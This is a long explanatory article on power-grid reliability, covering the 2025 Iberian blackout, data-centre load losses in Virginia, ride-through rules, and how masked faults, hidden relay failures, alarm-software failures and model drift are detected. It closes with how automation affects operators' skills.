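ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes that day's blackout as the first in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator trips and rising voltage. Such events may not stay rare, since ENTSO-E also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia, as Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

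Europe's official scale for grid incidents would not have recorded the high voltage in Spain as a violation. According to the extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a post on a Spanish blog, the voltage stayed above 110% of normal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only periods longer than 30 seconds. The oscillations that morning did not count either. Anyone relying on the scale for early warnings would have seen none until the generators began to trip.

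### Which devices broke the rules

| Equipment | What it did | Was it following the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Relays on the Virginia lines | Cleared every fault | Yes |
| Virginia data centres | Moved to backup power | No NERC standard applied to them |
| Some Spanish generators | Tripped too early or on a measurement from the wrong place | No |
| Spanish generators that tripped at the permitted voltage | Disconnected to protect themselves | Yes |
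| Some conventional Spanish power stations | Provided less voltage control than expected | No, unless they had an exemption |
| Rooftop solar in Spain | Tripped on high voltage | No ride-through rule covered installations this small |
| Load-shedding relays | Disconnected customers as frequency fell | Yes, but the plan did not suit this event |

At least ten trips in Spain broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some plants disconnected instantly because of high voltage measured away from their grid connection. Voltage inside a large solar farm can be several percent higher than at the connection. A relay inside the farm might measure 112% of normal voltage and trip while the grid is at 108%, a level the plant should tolerate.

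The true number of wrong trips may be higher. During the first phase of the investigation, the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Small solar installations were even harder to study because distribution companies could not see their output in real time, and the panel's information on household systems came from one inverter manufacturer.

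Better enforcement would have prevented some of the Spanish trips, but it would not have widened the narrow gap between the operating limit and the permitted trip voltage. It would have made no difference in Virginia, where no grid standard applied to the data centres. An auditor could have checked each data centre the day before and found every setting as the owner intended, without discovering that together they could disconnect 1,500 megawatts of demand at once.

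### Shared settings, separate tests

Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the problem arose because companies copied the same designs from one campus to the next, and that no individual setting was wrong. Cautious settings are rational for a data-centre owner, because a needless move to battery costs almost nothing and a crashed rack of servers costs a great deal. But the copying gave thousands of devices similar settings, and nobody had arranged for some to wait while others acted.

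The effect of copying the same settings across sites is easy to underestimate because it doesn't change the average loss. Suppose 100 data centres draw 15 megawatts each, and each has a 1% chance of leaving the grid during a given fault. If they respond independently, a fault removes 15 megawatts on average, and the chance of losing ten or more sites together is less than one in a million. If they all have the same setting and experience the same dip, the average loss is still 15 megawatts, but there is now a 1% chance of losing all 1,500 megawatts at once. The common causes that defeat duplicate channels in a chemical plant make backup equipment fail together, whereas the trouble in Virginia came from backup equipment working at the same time.

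No standard planning study predicted the many losses of computing load that NERC has analysed since 2022, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). Spain's grid had also passed its contingency analysis that morning. But that analysis normally assumes that when one line or power plant is lost, everything else stays connected, so it will give the wrong answer if the loss causes dozens of other plants to disconnect themselves.

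Nobody can short-circuit lines around Ashburn to test how the sites' protection settings act together, so a joint test has to run in a simulator. The simulator needs the actual trip, counting and reconnection settings from every large site, and NERC has asked planners to collect them. POWER Magazine reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT tells planners who doubt a site's settings to assume that the site disconnects if voltage falls below 75% for 20 milliseconds and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation.

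All six dips in July 2024 were deeper and longer than that. Under ERCOT's assumption, every doubtful site would therefore have disconnected at the first dip, but most of the real sustained loss came at the third. The assumption is too pessimistic for 2024 but looks closer to what happened in 2026. It also gives owners a good reason to share their real settings, because ERCOT no longer has to count a site as disconnecting if its owner can prove that it stays connected.

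Even with the right settings, many planning simulations average out the very fast changes that power electronics respond to. Electromagnetic transient simulations follow the voltage wave itself, but they need much more data and computing time. In August 2026, NERC's standards committee stopped a project on this kind of modelling, intending to reconsider it under a new process (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*). The delay is unfortunate, but companies can still run these studies without a standard.

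### Too much automation, or too little?

The Spanish case supports more automation at least as strongly as it supports less. The remaining shunt reactors could have absorbed some of the excess reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. They had only 19 seconds between the Granada plants tripping and the next large group tripping. Generators that automatically absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose would have acted soon enough to help. According to Digital Substation's summary, the panel recommended that all generators, including wind and solar, operate this way.

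Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, denied any wrongdoing. The panel did not assign liability, so its report does not settle how to divide the blame between the grid company and the generators.

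Automatic voltage control would need coordination too. If every reactor in a region switched on at 430 kilovolts, the voltage could drop sharply, and devices set to trip on low voltage might disconnect. Engineers can avoid this by giving reactors different thresholds and delays, as they already do with relays, but someone has to be responsible for the settings across the whole region.

Forbidding equipment from tripping would also be unwise. High voltage can destroy insulation and electronics, and a damaged transformer can take many months to replace. Plants that disconnect in time are available to restart. The important settings are the voltage at which they trip and how long they wait first. A setting that is safe for a solar farm's owner may disconnect the farm sooner than is safe for the grid.

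The Virginia events are somewhat reassuring, because PJM absorbed the loss of 3.8% of its demand without a blackout and the data centres kept their computers running. But the losses grew from about 1,500 megawatts to about 3,800 in two years, and July's came on a weekday morning when PJM was supplying almost 100,000 megawatts. On a mild night with lower demand, the same loss would be a larger share of the total, and more generators might already be running at their minimum and unable to reduce output. A dispatcher would be unwise to treat these three events as evidence that the grid could handle a loss twice as large.

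### What a ride-through rule asks for

Ride-through is the ability of a generator or a load to stay connected during a brief disturbance. A rule usually sets how far the voltage can depart from normal, and for how long, before the equipment may disconnect. For example, a site might have to stay connected through a drop to 25% of normal voltage for 150 milliseconds and a drop to 75% for one second.

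A rule of that kind would cover each dip in July 2024 separately but not necessarily the counting scheme, so it would have to specify how many dips in a row a site must tolerate. For data centres with a UPS, it would also have to define "staying connected", because the computers may run on batteries during the dip while their demand disappears from the grid. A practical version could allow this if most of the demand returns within about a second. After a longer absence, the rule would need to slow the return, because a thousand megawatts coming back at once would disturb the grid again.

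Savalia, though on the data-centre side, openly acknowledges that some sites need only new settings, while others need changes to the manufacturer's software or a redesign that takes years, and that part of the existing stock cannot comply at all. Savalia also mentions commissioning tests that move the voltage 10% up and down while the computers are running. These tests are useful but much milder than the dips of July 2024, which cut the voltage by 60 to 75%.

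Inverters at wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards followed. By 2026, regulators were moving faster with data centres than they had with inverters.

| Date | Action | Does it bind data centres? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert to grid companies | No |
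| 16 July 2026 | The US federal energy regulator, FERC, orders NERC to file standards by 31 December | Not directly |
| 1 August 2026 | Ride-through rules take effect in Texas | Yes, for sites they cover |
| 16 November 2026 | PJM files its own proposal with FERC | Not without FERC's approval |
| November 2026 | NERC files its proposal with FERC | Not without FERC's approval |
| 1 March 2027 | NERC's plan for a second set of standards is due | No |

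A Level 3 alert is the strongest kind NERC issues. This one contained seven "essential actions", including yearly stability studies, fault recorders at data centres, and direct communication between control rooms and the people who run the sites. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August. But the alert does not make the actions compulsory, and NERC sent it to grid companies because data centres were not yet on its register.

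FERC issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) six days before the largest of the Virginia losses. NERC had already planned to file standards by the end of 2026, and the order made that deadline mandatory. FERC had also told PJM in June that it was concerned that PJM's rules lacked ride-through requirements for large loads, according to the American Public Power Association.

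NERC met the deadline weeks early. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported on 2 December that NERC and PJM had both submitted proposals to FERC in November. NERC's drafts have three parts. The first covers connection studies and data for models, the second communication and operators' instructions, and the third protection coordination and disturbance recording. The third could bring a utility's reclosing sequence and a customer's dip counter into the same review, which would address the direct cause of most of the 2024 loss.

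But none of the three sets a minimum ride-through. PJM said in August that NERC would leave this to standards it expected in 2027. PJM's filing is meant to set a minimum sooner in its region, and PJM staff have said they will work with existing data centres on a transition. Until FERC approves a requirement, a data centre in Virginia can still disconnect from the grid after one voltage dip without breaking a NERC standard.

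Size thresholds leave another gap. The standards that passed NERC's final ballot in October apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). An earlier draft set the thresholds at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds spare smaller companies a lot of paperwork, but 30 sites of 40 megawatts with the same UPS settings could drop 1,200 megawatts at once, and none of them would have to register. Spain's rooftop panels posed the same problem on a much smaller scale.

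European grid companies and regulators still have to carry out the panel's recommendations, which include a common operating range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, checks on the protection settings at every site, and new ride-through requirements for generators below one megawatt. Lowering Spain's upper limit from 435 to 420 kilovolts would restore 15 kilovolts of margin before the first permitted trips, provided operators have enough working equipment to hold the voltage there. The panel also wants defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes, because the existing load shedding could not.

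Texas has gone furthest with rules for data centres. Its utility commission approved them on 9 July 2026, and the first sites built to the new standard were due to come online in November, according to Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper, who runs ON.energy, a vendor in this market, presents the new sites as proof that firm rules work. It is too early to conclude that, because the real test is whether a group of these sites stays connected through a nearby fault.

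## How is a fault detected when the controller is compensating for it?

Nobody at PJM could miss the loss of 3,800 megawatts, but other faults are hidden because a controller compensates for them, which engineers call masking. Most methods for finding masked faults are fixed calculations, though some newer detectors use machine learning.

### A leaking tank

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres supplies a process with 50 litres of water a minute. A fixed-logic controller adjusts the inflow valve to hold the level at 1.5 metres. Each 1% of opening lets in 1 litre a minute, so the valve is normally 50% open. An alarm sounds if the level falls to 1.3 metres. Then corrosion opens a leak that grows by 1 litre a minute every day.

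| Day | Leak (litres a minute) | Inflow valve | Level | Low-level alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.5 m | Off |
| 20 | 20 | 70% | 1.5 m | Off |
| 49 | 49 | 99% | 1.5 m | Off |
| 51 | 51 | 100% | Falling 0.5 mm a minute | Sounds after 6 hours 40 minutes |

On day 20 the level is the same as on day 0, and the only sign of trouble is that the valve has moved from 50% to 70%. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open. By then the tank has lost about 1.8 million litres.

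The controller has also been using up its reserve. On day 49, if the process had needed an extra 5 litres a minute, the valve could have supplied only 1. Similarly, the office cooling controller that partly made up for two failed compressors had less spare capacity to handle a heatwave.

The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark, includes faults that its controllers compensate for. In one standard fault, the temperature of the cooling water entering a condenser suddenly changes. The control loops bring the separator's temperature back to normal in about ten hours, according to *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018). *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes faults on the same benchmark after which the measurements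 return to normal but some valves and other inputs do not.

An operator can therefore learn more from the position of the tank's valve than from the tank's level. But the position alone doesn't identify the fault, because at least three things could have moved the valve to 70%.

| Explanation | Valve command | Inflow meter | Outflow meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process is drawing more water | 70% | 70 | 70 |
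| The tank is leaking | 70% | 70 | 50 |
| Something is partly blocking the inflow valve | 70% | 50 | 50 |

Anyone who looked only at flows and levels could easily miss the blocked valve, since all of those are normal. The fault shows up only when somebody compares what the controller commanded with what the valve delivered. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses the commanded effort in its calculations because a measurement of the delivered effort already includes the effect of the weakened actuator.

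### Comparing measurements with a prediction

A residual is the difference between a measurement and what a model predicts. For the tank, the model is simply that water flowing in, minus water flowing out, equals the change in the amount stored. Bregon, Alonso-Gonzalez and Pulido (2013), in *Description of a case study*, write this balance for a similar tank, and rearranging it gives a residual:

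r = Qᵢ − Qₒ − A × (rate of change of level)

Here Qᵢ is the inflow, Qₒ the outflow and A the floor area. On a healthy tank r stays near zero. On day 20 it is 70 − 50 − 0, or 20 litres a minute, which is the size of the leak. (In Bregon and colleagues' tank the controller moves the outflow valve, so a leak would make it close the valve and the process would get less water.)

The residual is never exactly zero because meters are imperfect, so engineers have to choose a threshold. If each flow meter has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 litre a minute, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 1.4 litres a minute. A threshold of three standard deviations, or 4.2 litres a minute, would reveal the leak on about day 5 instead of day 51.

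The same residual would not detect a slow drift in the level sensor. Suppose the sensor's reading drifts downwards by 1 centimetre a day. The controller adds water to correct the apparent drop, so the true level rises while the display stays at 1.5 metres. The added water is only 20 litres a day, or 0.014 litres a minute, which is far below the threshold. After a month the water is 30 centimetres too high. A second level sensor would expose the drift, unless it drifted in the same way.

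On a large plant, even the controller's effort may look normal if engineers check one variable at a time. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, simulated a severe loss of one feed to the Tennessee Eastman plant. They added a small test signal to one set point and recorded how reactor pressure, a cooling valve and product composition responded, with ten runs for each condition. The pressure and the cooling valve each stayed within the band that covers 95% of normal behaviour, but the fault was clearly detectable when they compared all three responses together (p < 0.0001).

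One of the standard multivariate statistics they used for comparison also rose during the feed loss, which weakens that result as support for their particular method. Their method also did not flag a change in the reactor's cooling water temperature, which the controller had offset by opening the valve further. Lippi and colleagues count this as avoiding a false alarm, since the plant's dynamics had not changed. But an operator who wants to know how much cooling capacity is left might still want to be alerted to the change.

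A test signal disturbs the plant, so its size matters. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes how to choose a signal that distinguishes between possible faults while a controller is running and stays within a set energy limit. In a simulated example, the method took 400 time steps to identify the correct model.

### Finding a bad reading on a grid

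Grid control rooms run a residual test every time they estimate the state of the network. The estimator takes the SCADA readings and finds the set of voltages and flows that fits them best. It then adds up how far the readings are from that fit:

J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂))² ÷ σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a reading, x̂ the best estimate of the grid's state, hᵢ(x̂) the value the reading should have in that state, and σᵢ the standard deviation of the meter's normal error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight. If the errors are only ordinary noise, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns.

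Suppose three meters measure the same power flow at different points on a line with negligible losses, and each meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. The best estimate of the flow is the average of the three readings, 103 megawatts.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Residual (MW) | Contribution to J | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −3 | 2.25 | −1.84 |
| B | 101 | −2 | 1.00 | −1.22 |
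| C | 108 | +5 | 6.25 | +3.06 |

J is 9.5. With three readings and one unknown, there are two degrees of freedom, and ordinary noise would push J above 9.21 only 1% of the time, so the estimator reports bad data. To find the faulty reading, it divides each residual by its standard deviation, which is 1.63 megawatts here. The ratio for meter C is above 3, a common threshold. The estimator drops the reading with the largest ratio and repeats the estimate, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes. Without meter C, the estimate is 100.5 megawatts and J falls to 0.125, well within the limit.

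Several kinds of error pass this test. If meter C had read 105, J would have been 3.5 and the estimator would have accepted a reading several megawatts too high. If there were only one meter, the estimate would equal its reading, so J would be zero however wrong the meter was. If all three meters were wrong by the same amount, J would not change. Readings of 100, 101 and 102 give a J of 0.5, and so do 108, 109 and 110.

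An attacker can exploit this by changing many readings at once so that together they describe a different but physically possible state. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) points out that this leaves every residual unchanged, so no test based on the residuals from a single moment can reveal the attack. Such an attack is harder on a real grid, because one designed with the usual linear approximation generally changes the residuals computed from the full alternating-current equations. Replacing the chi-squared test with a neural network does not necessarily help. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) extends the argument to any method that scores readings by how well a model reproduces them.

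Operators can check whether the estimated state is plausible as well as whether the readings agree. If three meters agree on 109 megawatts at 3 am, but the line has never carried more than 60 at that hour, the readings are worth investigating. But the flow may be real, so this check also produces false alarms.

### Protection that is broken but looks healthy

Residual tests can't detect a fault that has no measurable effect, and a protection relay with a hidden failure may show no sign of it for years. Arun Phadke, James Thorp and colleagues developed the idea of hidden failures in the 1990s. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a Virginia Tech report from that work, covers failed components, wrong settings and incorrect wiring that stay undetected until another event causes them to start a cascade. It also defines a region of vulnerability, the part of the grid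 where an event will trigger the defect.

Suppose, for example, that the relay on the 20-ohm line from earlier has a second, delayed setting that reaches 24 ohms, and its timer has stuck so that the delay is gone. The relay still handles every fault on its own line correctly. But if a fault occurs within the first 4 ohms of the next line, the relay trips at the same time as that line's own relay, and the grid loses two lines instead of one. If the next line is also 20 ohms long and has one fault a year at a random point, the defect will cause this about once every five years.

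*The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) cites an estimate that relay misoperations cause 70% of the incidents in which a grid loses two elements. PSERC (2002), a US university research centre, treats hidden failures as the natural result of designing relays for dependability at the expense of security. A relay that trips too readily does no harm when there are no faults, so nobody has a reason to inspect it.

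Engineers disagree about whether duplicate relays should come from different makers, as duplicate sensors in a chemical plant ideally do. Barnes and colleagues recommend identical relays. They argue that relays from different makers often contain parts from the same suppliers, and that staff configuring two unfamiliar devices are more likely to get a setting wrong. The second argument is serious because wrong settings often cause misoperations, but two identical relays will also both accept the same wrong setting.

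### Watchdogs, heartbeats and tests

A watchdog is a timer that a program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the device or raises an alarm. A heartbeat is a regular signal between devices, and the receiver raises an alarm when the signal stops.

Two older relay schemes show how a heartbeat exposes a failed communications channel. In both, relays at the two ends of a line use the channel to stop each other from tripping for a fault elsewhere. In a blocking scheme, a relay transmits only when it detects such a fault, so a failed channel can go unnoticed until a blocking signal doesn't arrive and a healthy line trips. In an unblocking scheme, the relays send a continuous tone and change it when they detect a fault on the line, so a failed channel is obvious immediately.

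Digital relays also test themselves, but Barnes and colleagues note that these tests do not cover faults in the circuits that bring measurements in or in the contacts that send the trip signal out. Self-tests also cannot detect incorrect settings. NERC's *PRC-005-7 Supplementary Reference and FAQ* (2023), non-binding guidance to a draft maintenance standard, says that manufacturers and users have not clearly documented what self-monitoring relays do and do not monitor.

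| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | A program that has hung | A program that runs but gives wrong results |
| Heartbeat | A dead device or link | A stalled function, if another part of the program sends the heartbeat |
| Self-test | A fault in the relay's processor or memory | Wrong settings; faulty input and output circuits |
| Comparison with a meter on a different sensor | A failed sensor or broken wiring | A trip contact that will not close |
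| Tripping the breaker | A stuck breaker or dead trip coil | Wrong settings |

NERC's guidance allows owners to count a real fault as a test of the breaker, which must operate at least once every six years. Under the same guidance, owners who rely on monitoring instead of hands-on tests should also monitor the path that carries the alarm, so that a failure of that path raises an alarm too.

Physical tests cover more than self-tests, but Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that maintenance becomes the main source of hidden failures. It is therefore sensible to finish a physical test by comparing the device's settings with the approved ones.

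### The alarm software that stopped in August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, one contributor was a failure in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The alarm software there, which ran on fixed logic, stopped working without any alert.

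The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until its memory buffers overflowed. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements, so the operators still had the information they needed on their screens. But operators cannot read thousands of values continuously, and they relied on alarms to know where to look.

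At 14:27 a major transmission line tripped and reclosed. Five minutes later AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for the event and dismissed AEP's report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to the backup computer, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The start-up diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff concluded that they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but the staff did not check with the control room.

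For part of this time, the pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines because they were repeating the last value they had received. The investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. At 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm, an operator first told the IT staff that alarms were not working. The cascade that spread the blackout began at about 16:06.

The diagnostics at 15:08 checked whether the alarm program was running, but not whether it was producing alarms. An ordinary heartbeat check could have missed the same fault. A better check would feed in a harmless test event every minute and raise an alarm through a separate channel if no matching message came out. Software could also have flagged the flat charts, since the power flow on a busy line never stays exactly constant for ten minutes.

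NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) argues that "the alarm processor failed" should not be listed as a cause, because the causes were what people and organisations did or failed to do. That is fair in this case, since the alarm program had failed before and FirstEnergy was running it with no notification if it failed again.

NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 88 reports of control-room software losing some function in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. These failures typically lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, lines or customers' supply. The total fell partly because companies concluded from a rule change in April 2019 that they no longer had to report partial losses. Losses of SCADA rose from 24 to 30 between 2019 and 2020. NERC advises companies to look for gaps in their alarms and to add fail-safes.

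### When a learned model goes out of date

A learned model can pass every self-test and still be wrong because the plant has changed since its training. CISA calls this model drift and lists changes to the production process as a possible cause. Detecting it means checking both for inputs unlike the training data and for a changed relationship between the inputs and the right answer.

For unusual inputs, software can measure how far a new combination of readings lies from the ones in the training data. It has to consider the readings together. Suppose that in the tank's training data, valve opening and outflow both average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.95 because the valve opens when the process draws more. If a and b are the two readings' distances from average in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation, the squared distance is

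d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

When demand rises and the valve and outflow readings both reach 65, d² is 2.3, below the 99% limit of 9.21. With a 15-litre leak, the valve is at 65% but the outflow stays at 50. Neither reading is unusual alone, but d² is 23, which is above the limit. The software can then warn the operator or hand control to a simpler controller. A large d² means only that the model's training data included few similar situations, so the first severe heatwave after training would also produce one.

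A changed relationship is harder to detect because the inputs may look familiar. Engineers have to compare predictions with what actually happened, and for a model that forecasts failures a month ahead, they have to wait a month. Where the answer arrives quickly, they can add up small errors over time. One standard method, the cumulative sum, updates a running total S with each new error e, measured in standard deviations:

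S = max(0, previous S + e − 0.25)

The cumulative sum method raises an alarm when S exceeds 8. If drift shifts the average error by half a standard deviation, this method detects it after about 29 readings. Waiting for a single error above three standard deviations takes about 161 readings. With no drift, both methods raise a false alarm about once in 740 readings, assuming the errors are independent. The cumulative sum would also suit the leaking tank.

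Automatic retraining can hide a fault. If the software retrains on recent data every week, a leak that grows slowly enough becomes part of what it treats as normal. Engineers can guard against this by keeping a fixed reference from when the plant was known to be healthy and comparing each retrained model with it before use.

Recent tests on grid models support combining learned software with fixed checks. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates the state of a standard 118-bus test grid. Corrupting between 10 and 50% of the network's inputs raised its errors considerably. A conventional statistical test placed in front of the network kept the errors low by finding and correcting the bad readings. The corrupted readings were sudden outliers, and slow drift in which every reading stays plausible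 would be harder to catch.

*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a similar benefit from physical knowledge. Detectors with added constraints based on how the grid's lines connect were better at separating normal readings from falsified ones than detectors that relied on data alone. This makes sense because the laws of physics still hold in conditions the training data never covered.

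### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector checks a machine once in each period, and one period in 1,000 contains a real fault. The detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy periods. Over 1,000 periods it will produce on average 0.99 true alarms and 9.99 false ones (1% of 999). The share of alarms that are real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

Ten out of eleven alarms are false, although the detector is accurate by most standards. Healthy periods are so much more common than faults that even a small error rate during them produces more false alarms than true ones.

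| Detector | True alarms per 1,000 periods | False alarms per 1,000 periods | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, 1% false alarms | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| Catches 100%, 1% false alarms | 1.00 | 9.99 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, 0.1% false alarms | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Two of the original detectors, both must agree | 0.98 | 0.10 | 91% |

Cutting false alarms greatly increases how far an operator can trust an alarm, while catching the last 1% of faults makes almost no difference. The figure in the last row depends on the two detectors erring independently. If their errors have a common cause, such as shared training data, the true figure could be much closer to 9%.

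Requiring an alarm condition to persist for several periods similarly removes random noise but delays the alarm. The error from a meter that always reads 5 litres too high will also persist, so this requirement won't remove it.

A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy is of little use without the rate of real faults and the number of false alarms per day. CISA's fictional generator project requires that erroneous alarms be rare and come with context, to prevent fatigue. The requirement would be better if it specified how rare they must be.

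### Alarm floods

False alarms increase in proportion to the number of detectors. If a plant installs 500 of the detectors above and each checks its machine every ten minutes, they will produce about five false alarms every ten minutes.

The main standards for alarm management in process plants are ISA-18.2 in the United States and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Under guidance in this field, about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable over the long run, about two is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten is a flood. AusNet's control room received about 1,000 notifications in five minutes when Keilor lost its communications.

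Under these standards, an alarm is a signal that needs a timely response from the operator. Staff review each proposed alarm and write down its likely cause, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. A signal that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm. This review, called rationalisation, often removes a large share of the alarms a plant has accumulated.

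Warnings about masked faults often fail that test, but they are still useful. On day 5 the tank is leaking 5 litres a minute and the valve has plenty of room left, so the operator does not need to act in the next ten minutes. The warning belongs on a list that maintenance staff review every day. If the valve opens past 90%, the operator needs an alarm, because a modest rise in demand could then empty the tank. Separating the two signals lets engineers set sensitive thresholds for the daily list, where a false warning leads to a short inspection, and stricter ones for the control room.

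Plants also suppress redundant alarms, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that somebody has deliberately switched off. This makes alarm floods smaller, but the logic has to identify redundant alarms correctly. Operators can also temporarily silence a faulty alarm, which the standards call shelving. A shelved alarm needs a time limit and an entry on the shift handover list, or it becomes a hidden failure itself.

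## How does anticipatory control change what operators know?

An alarm is useful only if the operator knows the plant well enough to respond, and automation changes how operators gain that knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) for factories and cockpits, where the automation followed fixed logic. Controllers that act on forecasts, whether their logic is fixed or learned, make the problem worse by removing the early signs of faults along with the faults themselves.

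### What automation leaves to people

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. Bainbridge pointed out that this can give operators an arbitrary collection of jobs, including taking over when the automation cannot handle a situation. By then something is probably already wrong with the process, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. But the automation has removed the daily work that kept operators skilled.

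Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while novices overshoot and correct, so the process swings around the target. An operator who has spent several years only watching may control the process like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own adjustments are causing the swings.

Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it. Many automated plants in 1983 relied on people who had once run them by hand, and the operators who replaced them would never have that experience. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but an operator who has to take over within a minute has to act without that knowledge.

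The learned controller on the Yokkaichi distillation column replaced roughly 35,000 rounds of manual valve adjustments a year. If operators have to switch it off, they will probably adjust the valves by hand, which newer staff may never have done.

Operators can quickly lose practice even when automation leaves some cases to them. Suppose five crews share a grid control room and deal with 50 line overloads a year, ten each. Software that resolves 96% of them leaves two a year, so each crew sees one every two and a half years on average. Those two are also likely to be harder than the rest, because the software could not resolve them.

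### What a forecast takes off the screen

Suppose a power line into a city can carry 1,000 megawatts, and an alarm sounds if the flow reaches 980. Software forecasts that demand will push the flow over the limit from 6 to 8 pm and then drop sharply, so it discharges a 200-megawatt-hour battery in the city to hold the flow at 950. But demand stays high after 8 pm.

| Hour | Flow without the battery | Battery output | Flow on the operator's screen | Energy left at end of hour |
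|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 pm | 990 MW | 40 MW | 950 MW | 160 MWh |
| 6–7 pm | 1,020 MW | 70 MW | 950 MW | 90 MWh |
| 7–8 pm | 1,030 MW | 80 MW | 950 MW | 10 MWh |
| 8–9 pm | 1,020 MW | 70 MW for 9 minutes, then none | 950 MW, then 1,020 MW | 0 |

Without the battery, the alarm would sound at about 5 pm, and the operator would have an hour to arrange other generation before the line reached its limit. With the battery, the first alarm sounds at 8:09 pm, when the line is already overloaded. The battery's charge has been falling all evening, but a screen designed around line flows would not show it.

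Operators' knowledge gaps grow on the evenings when the forecast is right. The operator sees a steady 950 megawatts and doesn't learn that hot weekdays strain this line, or how close the battery came to running out. A reactive system at least leaves an alarm or a tripped breaker for the crew to discuss afterwards.

An evening without alarms also gives the operator time to look after the rest of the grid. Most experiments on this trade-off test automation that advises or acts on present conditions and then fails during a session, so they are only indirect evidence about operators who work with a forecasting controller for years.

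### Taking over after a failure

Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have stopped following a process that automation runs and are slow to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with students and a simulated navigation task. An expert system (software that recommends decisions using stored rules) gave five levels of support, from none, through advice and actions that needed consent, to full automation. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it heavily took longer to decide what to do.

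Their situation awareness was also lower, mainly because they understood the situation less well. They still perceived the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working through the information to passively receiving it. AusNet's operators had a similar gap in understanding when Keilor lost its protection, but a flood of alarms caused it.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber then tested thirty participants on a control task that changed over time. Automating the execution of decisions helped most while everything worked, but it made recovery from a failure worse. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and improved awareness. When people and software generated the options together, they did worse than either did alone, so designers cannot assume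 that collaboration will combine the strengths of both.

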